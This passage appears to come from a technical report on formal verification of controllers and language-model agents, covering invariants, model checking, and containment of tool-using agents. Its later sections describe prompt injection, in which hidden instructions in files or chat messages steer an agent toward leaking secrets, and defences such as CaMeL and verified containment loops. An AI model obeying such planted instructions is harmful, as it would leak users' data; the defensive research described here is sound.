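An invariant keeps the resulting errors from accumulating, because it requires a proof about only one step. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from a candidate set I that contains the initial states and no unsafe ones. Write s for the state, a for the action and s′ for the next state. The set I is an invariant if this formula holds for all values:

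(s in I) and (a = C(s)) and Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ (s′ in I),

where C is the policy and Env(s, a, s′) means that the environment can move from s to s′ after action a. Zhou and Tripakis replace this formula with two smaller ones, linked by a condition on states and actions that they call a bridge:

- (s in I) and (a = C(s)) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)
- Bridge(s, a) and Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ (s′ in I)

The first formula suits a neural network verifier because it contains no dynamics, and the second suits a general logic solver because it contains no network. If both hold, the original formula holds too.

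A bridge that restricts only the actions may be too weak, for the same reason that bounding the policy and dynamics separately is too loose. Suppose a counter must cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Action 1 resets it to 0, action −1 adds one, and the policy outputs 1 only at 3. The bridge "a is −1 or 1" allows action −1 at 3, which takes the counter to 4. The bridge "a is −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3" is strong enough.

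Zhou and Tripakis construct the bridge automatically. Their program starts with one box that covers I and uses bound propagation to find a range that contains all the policy's actions there. The logic solver Z3 then checks whether any state in the box, combined with any action in the range, can lead out of I. If every combination leads out, I is not an invariant. If only some do, the program halves the box in each dimension and repeats. The finished bridge is a list of boxes, each with a range of actions.

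In their tests, a policy steers an object across a plane, and each step adds a tenth of the action to the position. The candidate invariant is a rectangle.

| Neurons in the policy | Single formula in Z3 | Two formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 64 | over 1 hour | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.9 s |

In a second version, the environment may shrink each movement to as little as half its original size. The method proved the invariant for all nine policy sizes, taking at most 5.2 seconds for each.

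These results show that separating the policy from the environment beats giving everything to a general solver, but not that it beats using a composed computation graph. Zhou and Tripakis tried to encode the policy and environment as one network, but the verifiers they used could not add a network's input to its output or represent nondeterminism in the environment. CLIPPER and alpha-beta-CROWN now handle such dynamics, with a bounded disturbance as an extra input.

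### Contracts from differential dynamic logic

Zhou and Tripakis need someone to supply the invariant. For some physical systems, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe, and Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse those proofs. Differential dynamic logic is a language for programs that combine assignments, free choices and differential equations, with rules for proving statements about them. A typical contract has the form

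initial condition → [(controller; plant)*] safe.

It means that the state is safe after any number of rounds from any permitted start, where in each round the controller acts and then the plant moves. The controller in the contract is an envelope, which is a set of permitted actions for each state.

One of their examples is cruise control. Suppose a car is p metres behind another that drives at constant speed, and is closing the gap at v metres per second. It can brake at up to B and chooses a new acceleration a every T seconds. A simple envelope permits a if the car will still have room to brake at the next decision:

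p − v·T − a·T²/2 > (v + a·T)²/(2B).

With p = 25, v = 10, B = 5 and T = 1, an acceleration of 1 is permitted because 14.5 is more than 12.1, but an acceleration of 2 is not, because 14 is less than 14.4.

The method has three steps:

1. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks a proof of the contract for the envelope, including an invariant.
2. A procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that determines which actions are permitted in each state.
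3. A neural network verifier checks that the policy's action satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant.

Teuber and colleagues prove that the contract then also holds for the policy, with no time limit. The third step contains no equations of motion, because the formula already accounts for them.

Such formulas contain squares and nested conditions, while most network verifiers are designed for simple linear constraints. The Mosaic algorithm encloses the nonlinear terms with OVERT's straight-line bounds and passes linear queries to nnenum. It then checks each possible counterexample region exactly, which makes the method complete. A ReLU network is linear within such a region, so the only variables in the exact check are the network's inputs.

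In their main test, Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs and is used after a different previous advisory. Assuming the other aircraft stays in level flight, they proved two networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one counterexample, a network reverses the earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs do not cover the "clear of conflict" output, and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft was not in level flight.

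The logic can also model the environment as an opponent. Teuber and colleagues trained a policy to steer an airship in wind, and it performed very well on average. But their analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely wind patterns that the tests had missed.

### Dosing an antibiotic

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) derive their own contract for a policy that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours, the policy receives the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs.

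In their model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration after t hours by

D·k·(e^(−m·t) − e^(−k·t)) / (V·(k − m)),

where k is the absorption rate, m is the elimination rate and V is the volume in which the drug spreads. This contribution rises to a peak and then falls. The contract requires that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose never exceeds the safe limit.

For a given patient, k, m and V are constants, so the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose and the contract is linear. Suppose k = 1 per hour, m = 0.1 per hour, V = 50 litres, the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and the current concentration is 30 milligrams per litre. The contract then permits doses of up to 646 milligrams.

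The network verifier Marabou checks the contract. Rocq, a proof assistant, checks a proof by induction that the contract keeps the concentration below the limit after any number of doses. The proof requires each dose to have passed its peak before the next one, so that the amount left over from earlier doses can only fall. The specification language Vehicle generates both the Marabou query and the corresponding assumption in Rocq.

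Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof. The printed theorem is also incomplete because it adds up the doses given by the policy but omits any drug already in the blood at the start. The contract does not require the treatment to work, so a policy that gives almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

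### When to split

Checking the policy and the environment separately allows larger policies because the network query no longer contains the dynamics. The proof about the environment no longer contains the network, so it can use induction, exponentials or an opponent's free choices. A Lyapunov or barrier query on a composed graph also covers unlimited time, so unlimited time alone is not a reason to split. But the dosing proof needs an induction that no network verifier can carry out. Splitting also saves work when developers retrain a policy, because they only have to repeat the network query.

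The main difficulty is finding the contract. Teuber and colleagues used a published envelope for the aircraft. Sirman and colleagues found their contract by hand, and they note that some systems have no sufficient condition that is linear in the network's inputs and outputs. Camera-based policies are harder still, because nobody can write down which images permit which actions. The contract has to refer to the state instead, so the verifier still needs a sensor model joined to the policy. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's runway system works this way, with the bound μ on the action as the contract.

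A contract can also reject safe actions because it ignores correlations between the parts. The dosing contract adds the new dose's peak to the full current concentration, although the old drug decays while the body absorbs the new dose. In the example, if the body has already absorbed the earlier doses, a 646-milligram dose would raise the concentration to about 35 at its peak, below the limit of 40. A joint analysis could permit a larger dose, which matters because too little vancomycin may fail to cure the infection.

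## A language model as the policy in a probabilistic model checker

Physical systems have infinitely many states, so the methods described so far have to cover whole regions of states at once. Some environments have only finitely many states, such as the squares of a board or the position and fuel level of a simulated taxi. There, a program can run the policy in every state it reaches, record the actions, and analyse the result without looking inside the policy, so the policy can be a language model.

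The usual description of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next states for each action. PRISM is a modelling language for writing MDPs as short programs. A policy picks one action in each state, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, where the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next state.

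Suppose an agent has to finish a job and can work quickly or carefully. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

| Action | Success | Try again | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Let p be the probability that an agent that always works quickly eventually fails. It fails at once with probability 0.05. With probability 0.15 it returns to the same state, where its probability of eventual failure is p again. Hence

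p = 0.05 + 0.15·p, so p = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%.

For an agent that always works carefully, the result is 0.01/0.51, or about 2.0%.

A probabilistic model checker sets up one such equation for every state and solves them together. Users write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), for example "the probability of eventual failure is at most 3%". The careful agent satisfies this property and the quick one violates it. PCTL can also restrict what happens before a goal is reached, for example by requiring that the agent reach the goal without a prior collision with probability at least 0.99.

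### Building only the states that the policy reaches

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. The tool runs the policy in the initial state and adds the possible next states for the chosen action. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear, and Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain.

The chain can be much smaller than the environment. In a task where a taxi must carry passengers without running out of fuel, the MDP has 8,576 states, but a trained policy reaches only 252 of them. COOL-MC built the resulting chain in about 5 seconds, and Storm found that the taxi never runs out of fuel under this policy.

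The saving is smaller when random events can lead to almost any state. In another task, an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on an n-by-n grid. The agent and the obstacles have two coordinates each, which gives n⁶ possible arrangements, and the policy's chain contains all of them. With n = 10, the chain has a million states and 29 million transitions. Building it took 52 minutes, and checking it took about 4 minutes. The full MDP had 119 million transitions and did not fit in the laptop's memory. The largest grid that worked was 11 by 11, with 1.8 million states.

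COOL-MC can also handle an imprecise sensor. If a fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the policy would take at any of the three. Some states then have several permitted actions, so Storm computes the best and worst probabilities over all ways of choosing among them.

### From trained network to language model

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use the same procedure with a language model as the policy. The action in state s is

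O(f(I(s))),

where I writes the state into a fixed text prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from its reply. If the reply contains no valid action, O can fall back on a default. The prompt has the role that the camera had in earlier sections: it determines what the policy can observe.

One task is a frozen lake like the one VenMAS analysed, but with 4 by 4 squares and known probabilities. The agent moves in the intended direction about a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The prompt describes the grid, lists the holes, gives the current position and requests only the name of an action. In the taxi task, the prompt gives the position, the remaining fuel and the location of the gas station, but nothing about passengers. In the third task, a trader buys and sells stocks and must not lose all its money and stocks.

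The table shows the probability of failure for five small open models and for a network trained on each task. The "States" column gives the number of states in the chain.

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | States | Lake: falls in | States | Market: bankrupt | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 6 | 0.98 | 17 | no result in 5 hours | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 11 | 0.97 | 17 | 0.15 | 691 |
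| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 11 | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 11 | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 48 |
| Trained network | 0 | 252 | 0.18 | 14 | 0 | 130 |

Most of the language models failed badly on the lake, and three of the five ran out of fuel with probability 1. These models were small enough to run on one ordinary computer, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

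Some of the zeros are weak evidence of a good policy. Mistral never falls into the water, but it reaches only four squares. Given the layout of the lake, the only policy that fits this result chooses "up" in every square of the top row. The agent slides back and forth along the edge, where there are no holes, and never reaches the goal. The trained network falls in 18% of the time, but its policy moves the agent toward the goal. Storm calculates that no policy can reach the goal with a probability above 0.822. Checking a property that also required reaching the goal would have revealed the flaw in Mistral's policy.

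DeepSeek's result of zero in the taxi task also calls for caution. Two of its replies contained no valid action, so the result depends on both the model and the fallback rule, and a different parser could change it.

Almost all the time went into running the language models. Llama took 678 seconds for its 691 market states, about one second each. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the lake, or about 15 minutes per state. The trained networks needed at most 5 seconds per task.

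### Why the weights never enter the proof

Storm receives only the finished chain, so the policy is effectively a table with one action for each reachable state, whether a small network or a language model with billions of weights filled it in. A larger model makes each query slower but does not make the equations harder to solve. In a MILP or a computation graph, however, every additional neuron makes the verifier's problem larger.

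The method depends on four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and few enough for the policy to run in each one it reaches.
- A fixed rule turns each state into the same text every time.
- The model always gives the same reply to the same text.
- The reply depends only on the current state, so the policy has no memory.

The result is exact for the PRISM program, up to a small numerical error, but not necessarily for the real environment. It covers only the states in the chain, because the table contains no information about states the policy did not reach.

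To make replies repeatable, Gross and colleagues fix the random seed of models they run themselves. But Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that cloud services may give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting that always selects the most likely next token.

Suppose a language model does the job from the first example and picks "quick" or "careful" with equal probability. If the tool runs it once and records "careful", Storm reports a failure probability of 2.0%. The true chain averages the two rows of the table, which gives a failure probability of 0.03 and a retry probability of 0.32 per attempt. The agent eventually fails with probability 0.03/0.68, or about 4.4%.

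A model checker can handle a policy that chooses actions at random if it has the probability of each action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to trained policies of this kind. Gross and colleagues could not do this for language models because the program that ran their models did not provide token probabilities. Even with token probabilities, the probability of an action would be hard to compute for a model that reasons before it answers, because a vast number of different texts can lead to the same action and their probabilities must all be added.

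Gross avoids the problem by taking the language model out of the loop. It reads the PRISM program and the property, and then writes the weights of a small ReLU network, number by number. For a whole-number input x, for example, the expression

ReLU(x − c + 1) − ReLU(x − c)

equals 1 if x is at least c and 0 otherwise, so a few neurons can express a rule such as "if the fuel is below 4, drive to the gas station". Once written, the network always gives the same action in the same state, and COOL-MC can check it.

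He tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on the lake, a taxi task with two jobs, and the stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network the model wrote reached the goal with the highest possible probability. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

A later run shows why the final check matters. The taxi had to finish two jobs without carrying a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of all states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states it never reached. The language model then received a list of mistakes and edited the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After feedback from the model checker, one more edit restored that probability to 1.

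These experiments also showed the limits of the table. When Gross added a third job to the taxi task, four of the six networks written for two jobs completed it with certainty. The other two never did, although Storm had correctly found that they always complete two jobs.

### Grouping states instead of listing them

Many planning problems have too many reachable states to list. Predicate abstraction groups states by whether they satisfy certain linear conditions, such as x ≥ y, and treats each group as a single state. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this to neural policies. Two groups are connected if the policy takes at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. This over-approximates the policy's behavior, so if no path leads to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

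Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the states with x ≥ y form one group, the states with x < y form another, and an action lowers x by 1. This action leads from the first group to the second only when x = y. The groups are connected when there is no policy, but a policy that never takes the action when x = y removes the connection.

The method encodes the network's neurons as constraints and gives them to a solver to find out whether the policy ever takes that action there. The proof therefore depends on the weights again, and the size of the network matters. The experiments used policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

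For a task with stacked blocks, the method proved policies safe from every permitted start. The proof could ignore the cost of moving each block, so it grouped states that differed only in these costs. Listing states one by one ran out of memory on every task except a small racetrack. Unrolling the policy step by step, in the style of NSVerify, covered at most seven steps on the other tasks before time ran out. On the racetrack, however, the abstraction proved nothing until it had so many conditions that every state was in its own group.

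*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilistic environments and computes upper and lower bounds on the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The program starts with one condition describing the unsafe states. When it finds a counterexample that no real run can follow, it adds conditions to rule out that counterexample.

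In tests, existing probabilistic model checkers "barely solve anything" when the neural policy is written directly into their input languages. COOL-MC avoids this problem by running the network outside the model checker. Predicate abstraction needs constraints for the whole network, so it is far from being able to handle language models. Even bounding the attention layers in the braking car's small camera network took a lot of computation.

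### What memory costs

Most language-model agents take the conversation so far as input, including their earlier actions and the outputs of their tools. If the next action depends on all of this, the state must include the whole history.

Suppose a tool can give 10 different replies at each step. An agent that receives only the latest reply has 10 possible inputs, but one that remembers every reply has 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. Running the model on every history would take about 32 billion years at a hundred queries per second.

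One way to reduce the number of histories is to follow only the likely ones. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) does this for text generation, where each state of the chain is the entire text so far. At each step, its method keeps every next token with a probability of at least 0.5% and sends the remaining probability to a special end state. It also stops extending a text when the text's total probability falls below 0.0001 or its length reaches 20 tokens. An earlier method in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also keeps only the most likely tokens.

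Because the cut-off texts might or might not have the property in question, the result is an interval:

probability in the chain ≤ true probability ≤ probability in the chain + probability cut off.

For a small model that plans manufacturing steps, the average probability of a complete, well-formed plan was between 0.974 and 1 after training on 70% of the data. After training on 1%, the interval was 0.128 to 0.991, which is too wide to be of much use. For a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas, the chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about 8 minutes to extract.

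This works when a few continuations have most of the probability. In the tool example, if all 10 replies are equally likely, every history of five replies has a probability of 0.00001. The same cut-off would discard all of them, and the interval for anything that happens later would run from 0 to 1. Text generation also has no environment that responds to the model, so Spieker and colleagues have not yet verified a language model and its environment together.

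Another way is to limit the memory itself. A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory values and chooses its action and next memory value from the current value and observation. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) describes how the controller and the environment again form a finite Markov chain, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory value. Research on recurrent networks has used this approach since at least *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020).

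A language-model agent would fit this scheme if it started each step with an empty context and carried only a short form with fixed fields from one step to the next. Four yes-or-no fields can be filled in 16 ways, so the 252 states of the taxi chain would become at most 4,032 pairs of taxi state and form if the taxi visited no new states. The agent would lose anything the form has no field for, and a proof about it would not apply to a version that keeps its full conversation.

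The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in its collection that checks the plans of language-model agents with PCTL in the style of PRISM. It describes two systems that come close. AgentGuard learns an MDP from an agent's behaviour and runs a model checker on it while the agent works. ProbGuard uses Markov chains with statistical bounds on the learning error. A learned model stands in for the agent, so it can omit a rare action that never occurred in the recorded runs.

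## Tool-using agents: tools and surrounding code as one program

A language-model agent consists of the model and ordinary code that assembles the prompt, reads the reply, checks permissions and calls tools such as a file reader or a mail program. Running the model in every state, as in the previous section, becomes impossible once the agent keeps a conversation history. The verifier can instead assume that each call to the model may return any value of the right type, and check that the surrounding code keeps the system safe for all of them. This treats the policy like the wind or the lighting in earlier sections, but with no limit on its output except its type.

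### A file reader and a mail program

Suppose an agent has two tools: read(f) returns the text of file f, and send(a, m) mails the text m to address a. The owner has marked some files as secret and has drawn up a list of approved addresses. The state consists of

- a flag t, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the model first receives text from a secret file;
- a log of sent mails, which stores each address with the value of t at that moment.

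In every round, the code passes the conversation so far to the model, receives one action, and does the following:

| Action returned by the model | If t = 0 | If t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public file | return the text | return the text |
| Read a secret file | return the text, set t to 1 | return the text |
| Send to an approved address | send and log | send and log |
| Send to any other address | send and log | refuse |

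The code ignores any other reply.

The invariant is that every log entry with t = 1 has an approved address. It holds at the start because the log is empty. Reading a file doesn't change the log. Sending adds an entry only if t is 0 or the address is approved, so the new entry satisfies the invariant. If the invariant holds before a round, it therefore holds afterwards, whatever the model returned. The proof has eight cases, one for each combination in the table, and a larger model or a longer conversation doesn't add any. The proof also covers a model that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

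The invariant is about flags, but the owner cares about text. No proof can show that the secret words never appear in a mail to a stranger, because a model that can return anything might guess them. However, one can prove noninterference, which here means that such mail does not depend on the secret. Suppose the agent runs twice with the same model and the same random choices, and only the contents of the secret files differ. The two runs are identical until the model first reads a secret file, and after that, unapproved addresses receive nothing. Those addresses therefore get the same mails in both runs, so the mails reveal nothing about the secret.

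The argument fails if the secret can travel by a route that the program leaves out. With a third tool that writes files, the model could copy a secret into a public file, and a later session could read that file with t = 0. A public file that quotes a secret one causes the same problem.

This method cannot prove that the requested mail is sent, because one of the permitted models requests the same public file in every round and the mail never goes out. Stricter permissions don't help, since they only make the code refuse more actions. If a programmer made the code send a default mail after ten rounds, the method could prove that some mail goes out, but not that it contains what the user wanted.

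### Proving the code around the model

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a property of this kind for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph of steps, and a loop follows the edge that matches the latest action. Moon and Varshney model this loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The language model is represented by a method without a body, so Dafny must assume it can return any value of its declared type.

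That type allows four kinds of action. The policy permits reading only inside a workspace folder, calling only tools on a list, and taking only a limited number of steps. The proof compares two state machines, an abstract one that describes safe behaviour and a concrete one that describes the loop. It shows that

- both machines start in matching states;
- whenever the loop takes a step, the abstract machine has a matching step for the same action;
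- if the abstract step is safe, so is the step of the loop.

By induction, every run of the loop matches a safe run of the abstract machine. Dafny then compiles the verified loop to Python.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through this loop. It does not cover bugs in Python or the operating system, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well. Its usefulness also depends on how narrow the permitted actions are. If one of them is "run this shell command", a proof that the agent performs only permitted actions rules out very little.

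Language models wrote the specification, the state machines and the proofs. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through the agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney worried that a model that sees the code might write a specification that merely describes it, so they hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They compared the results with runs in which the model could see everything.

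A different failure appeared in one comparison, where the specification template had no field for the sensitive action of a document-search agent. The model given the code left the nearest field empty, which made the safety condition trivially true. The same would happen in the mail example if the code never wrote to the log, because every entry in an empty log has an approved address. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic checks on the quality of the specification missed the problem.

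### CaMeL: tracking every value while the plan runs

The flag in the mail example is crude because it blocks even a lunch invitation to an outside address once the model has read a secret file. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tracks each value separately. It is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools, and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a hand-written policy for that tool checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

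For example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. The plan has three lines: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a fourth line, because the privileged model never reads the channel. The attacker can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address. But the interpreter labels any address extracted from the channel as untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient denies the call, even if the address really is Bob's.

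This caution makes the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark covering office work, banking, travel and chat. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They also object that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, even though an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste it in, and that a company with hundreds of tools would have to maintain hundreds of policies.

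CaMeL checks each call while the agent runs. These checks are only as reliable as the interpreter and the policies, and in 2025 Tallam and Miller noted that the evidence for both came from benchmarks, not a proof. They propose proving noninterference for the interpreter in a proof assistant. Like the mail example, this would combine code that blocks calls at run time with an advance proof that blocking those calls is sufficient.

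### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL generates its plan as a short program before any tool runs, so a model checker can examine the plan first. CaMeLoT adds this step by turning the plan into a finite-state machine with one state for each point in the program. It labels the states with the tools called and the trustworthiness of their arguments. The model checker nuXmv then checks the machine against rules in computation tree logic, such as "whenever the agent sends a message, the recipient is trusted".

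The machine over-approximates the plan. It ignores the conditions of branches and loops, so either branch may run and a loop may repeat any number of times. A value counts as untrusted if whether it can be trusted depends on facts known only at run time. For instance, a calendar entry is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the plan does not show who wrote it. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan.

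Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express the trust rules of 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in this form. They then ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no plan repair:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both complete the task | 42 |
| Both block the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT completes the task | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completes the task | 7 |
| The plan does not do what the user asked | 22 |

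CaMeLoT and CaMeL agree on 59 of the 75 tasks with a workable plan. Most disagreements arise because CaMeL blocks a plan for reasons known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT is meant to run in front of CaMeL, and if every plan had to pass both, only 42 of the 97 tasks would be completed without repair. None of these runs contained an attack, so the 17 plans that both systems blocked were for legitimate tasks, and the experiment does not measure how many attacks either system stops.

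Fixing the plan in advance also makes it possible to prove some guarantees that could not be proved in the mail example. If the plan is "read the report, then send it to the manager", every path through it reaches the send command, and no later choice by the privileged model can prevent that. For a test modelled on a security team's work, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and, for each rule, a plan that breaks it. One rule required the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

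Such a proof shows only that the plan calls the tool. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so the mail server may still reject the message. Someone also has to state what the user wanted. In another experiment, a language model read each of the 97 requests and filled in a form listing the required actions, and ordinary code turned the form into formulas. The list of actions that change something, such as sending a message, was exactly right for 85 requests. It was acceptable for three more because it correctly treated an action as conditional. For the other nine, the model checker would have tested the plan against the wrong requirement.

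Many agents follow a fixed workflow graph drawn by a developer, so a single check of the graph covers all requests. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts such graphs from four popular frameworks and checks, for example, whether the agent can reach a destructive tool without human approval. Checking takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that of 18 workflows tested, 5 (27%) had structural defects, such as steps with no exit, and 10 (55%) lacked a required human approval. The sample was small and hand-picked, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how common the problems are in practice. *Lean4Agent* (2026) questions the value of purely structural checks, arguing that current models seldom make structural mistakes. That objection does not apply to missing approvals, which are policy faults rather than structural ones.

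### Where the model of the tools comes from

All of these proofs depend on a description of the tools. In the mail example, the description had to include the fact that reading a file never sends mail. People write most of these descriptions by hand, and the details can be hard to specify in advance. CaMeL has rules for labelling the output of 46 AgentDojo tools, and CaMeLoT could fully reproduce the trust labels for only 24 of those.

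Software is easier to describe than a runway or a camera. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that programs behave approximately like deterministic state machines and that their failures leave traces such as error codes. If a tool's source code is available and simple enough, it can go directly into the composed model as an exact encoding. Otherwise, a person or a language model has to write a substitute.

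A code world model is a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. *Code World Model* (2026) describes several systems that use one. In WorldCoder, a language model writes a Python program and revises it while interacting with the environment. Dainese and colleagues use a tree search to guide the writing, and Lehrach and colleagues generate programs that specify a game's legal moves, observations and scoring. Unlike a neural network that predicts the next state, such a program can be read, replayed and verified, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) emphasises.

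A program verified in this sense may still model the world incorrectly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts a program if it has the right form and runs in a sandbox without breaking declared invariants, with an optional review by a second model. These tests show that the program is consistent with the stated rules, but they cannot reveal that a rule is missing.

Accuracy is usually measured by playing random moves and counting how often the program predicts the next state correctly. Lehrach and colleagues used this test, and a planner that used the resulting programs to search ahead played better than the language model alone. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced that result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that passing the test does not guarantee that a program is good enough for planning.

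Rare rules are one reason to expect this. Suppose a program omits a rule that applies to one in every 10,000 random moves. The program is right on 99.99% of random moves, and a test of 1,000 independent ones misses the error about 90% of the time. A planner, an attacker or a verifier doesn't choose moves at random, so it may go straight to the exception. In the mail example, an approved address might forward its mail to an outside contractor whenever its owner is on holiday. If the code world model omits this forwarding, one could prove that the secret stays inside the company in the model, even though the real system could leak it. In this report's terms, a code world model is a surrogate unless someone proves that it covers everything the real tool can do.

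### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI safety in general. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system affects its environment;
- a safety specification, which defines acceptable behaviour;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.

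The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible, but it need not be complete. The pendulum proofs fit this pattern, with the equations of motion as the world model and a limit on the angle as the specification. The proposal extends the same approach to much more capable systems and much larger parts of the world.

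Most large models are too complex to verify, so the proposal relies on a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, explains the idea in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI may run any computation, but it has to deliver each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper only checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

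Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, collecting accurate enough data about the initial conditions would be very hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one biology proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

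Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that uses only this limit is valid whatever the exact value below it. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching from the AI to a simpler backup system if observations contradict the model. Agustín Martínez Suñé adds, in answer to Dickson, that a specification may limit the probability of harm without promising a failure rate of zero.

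One commenter under Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The commenter also argues that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This second argument is weak because every guarantee in this field assumes that a model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't, although sometimes too late.

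The doubt about useful over-approximations is harder to answer. Another commenter asks what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. In the mail example, it was harmless to assume that the language model might do anything, because the code could still block its actions. But if the owner wants to prove that the secret never becomes public, the proof must also cover the approved recipients, who are people, and no code can stop them from publishing it. If the owner assumes they might do anything, the proof fails. Any narrower assumption about them needs evidence that a verifier cannot supply. The image models for taxiing and braking also needed such evidence.

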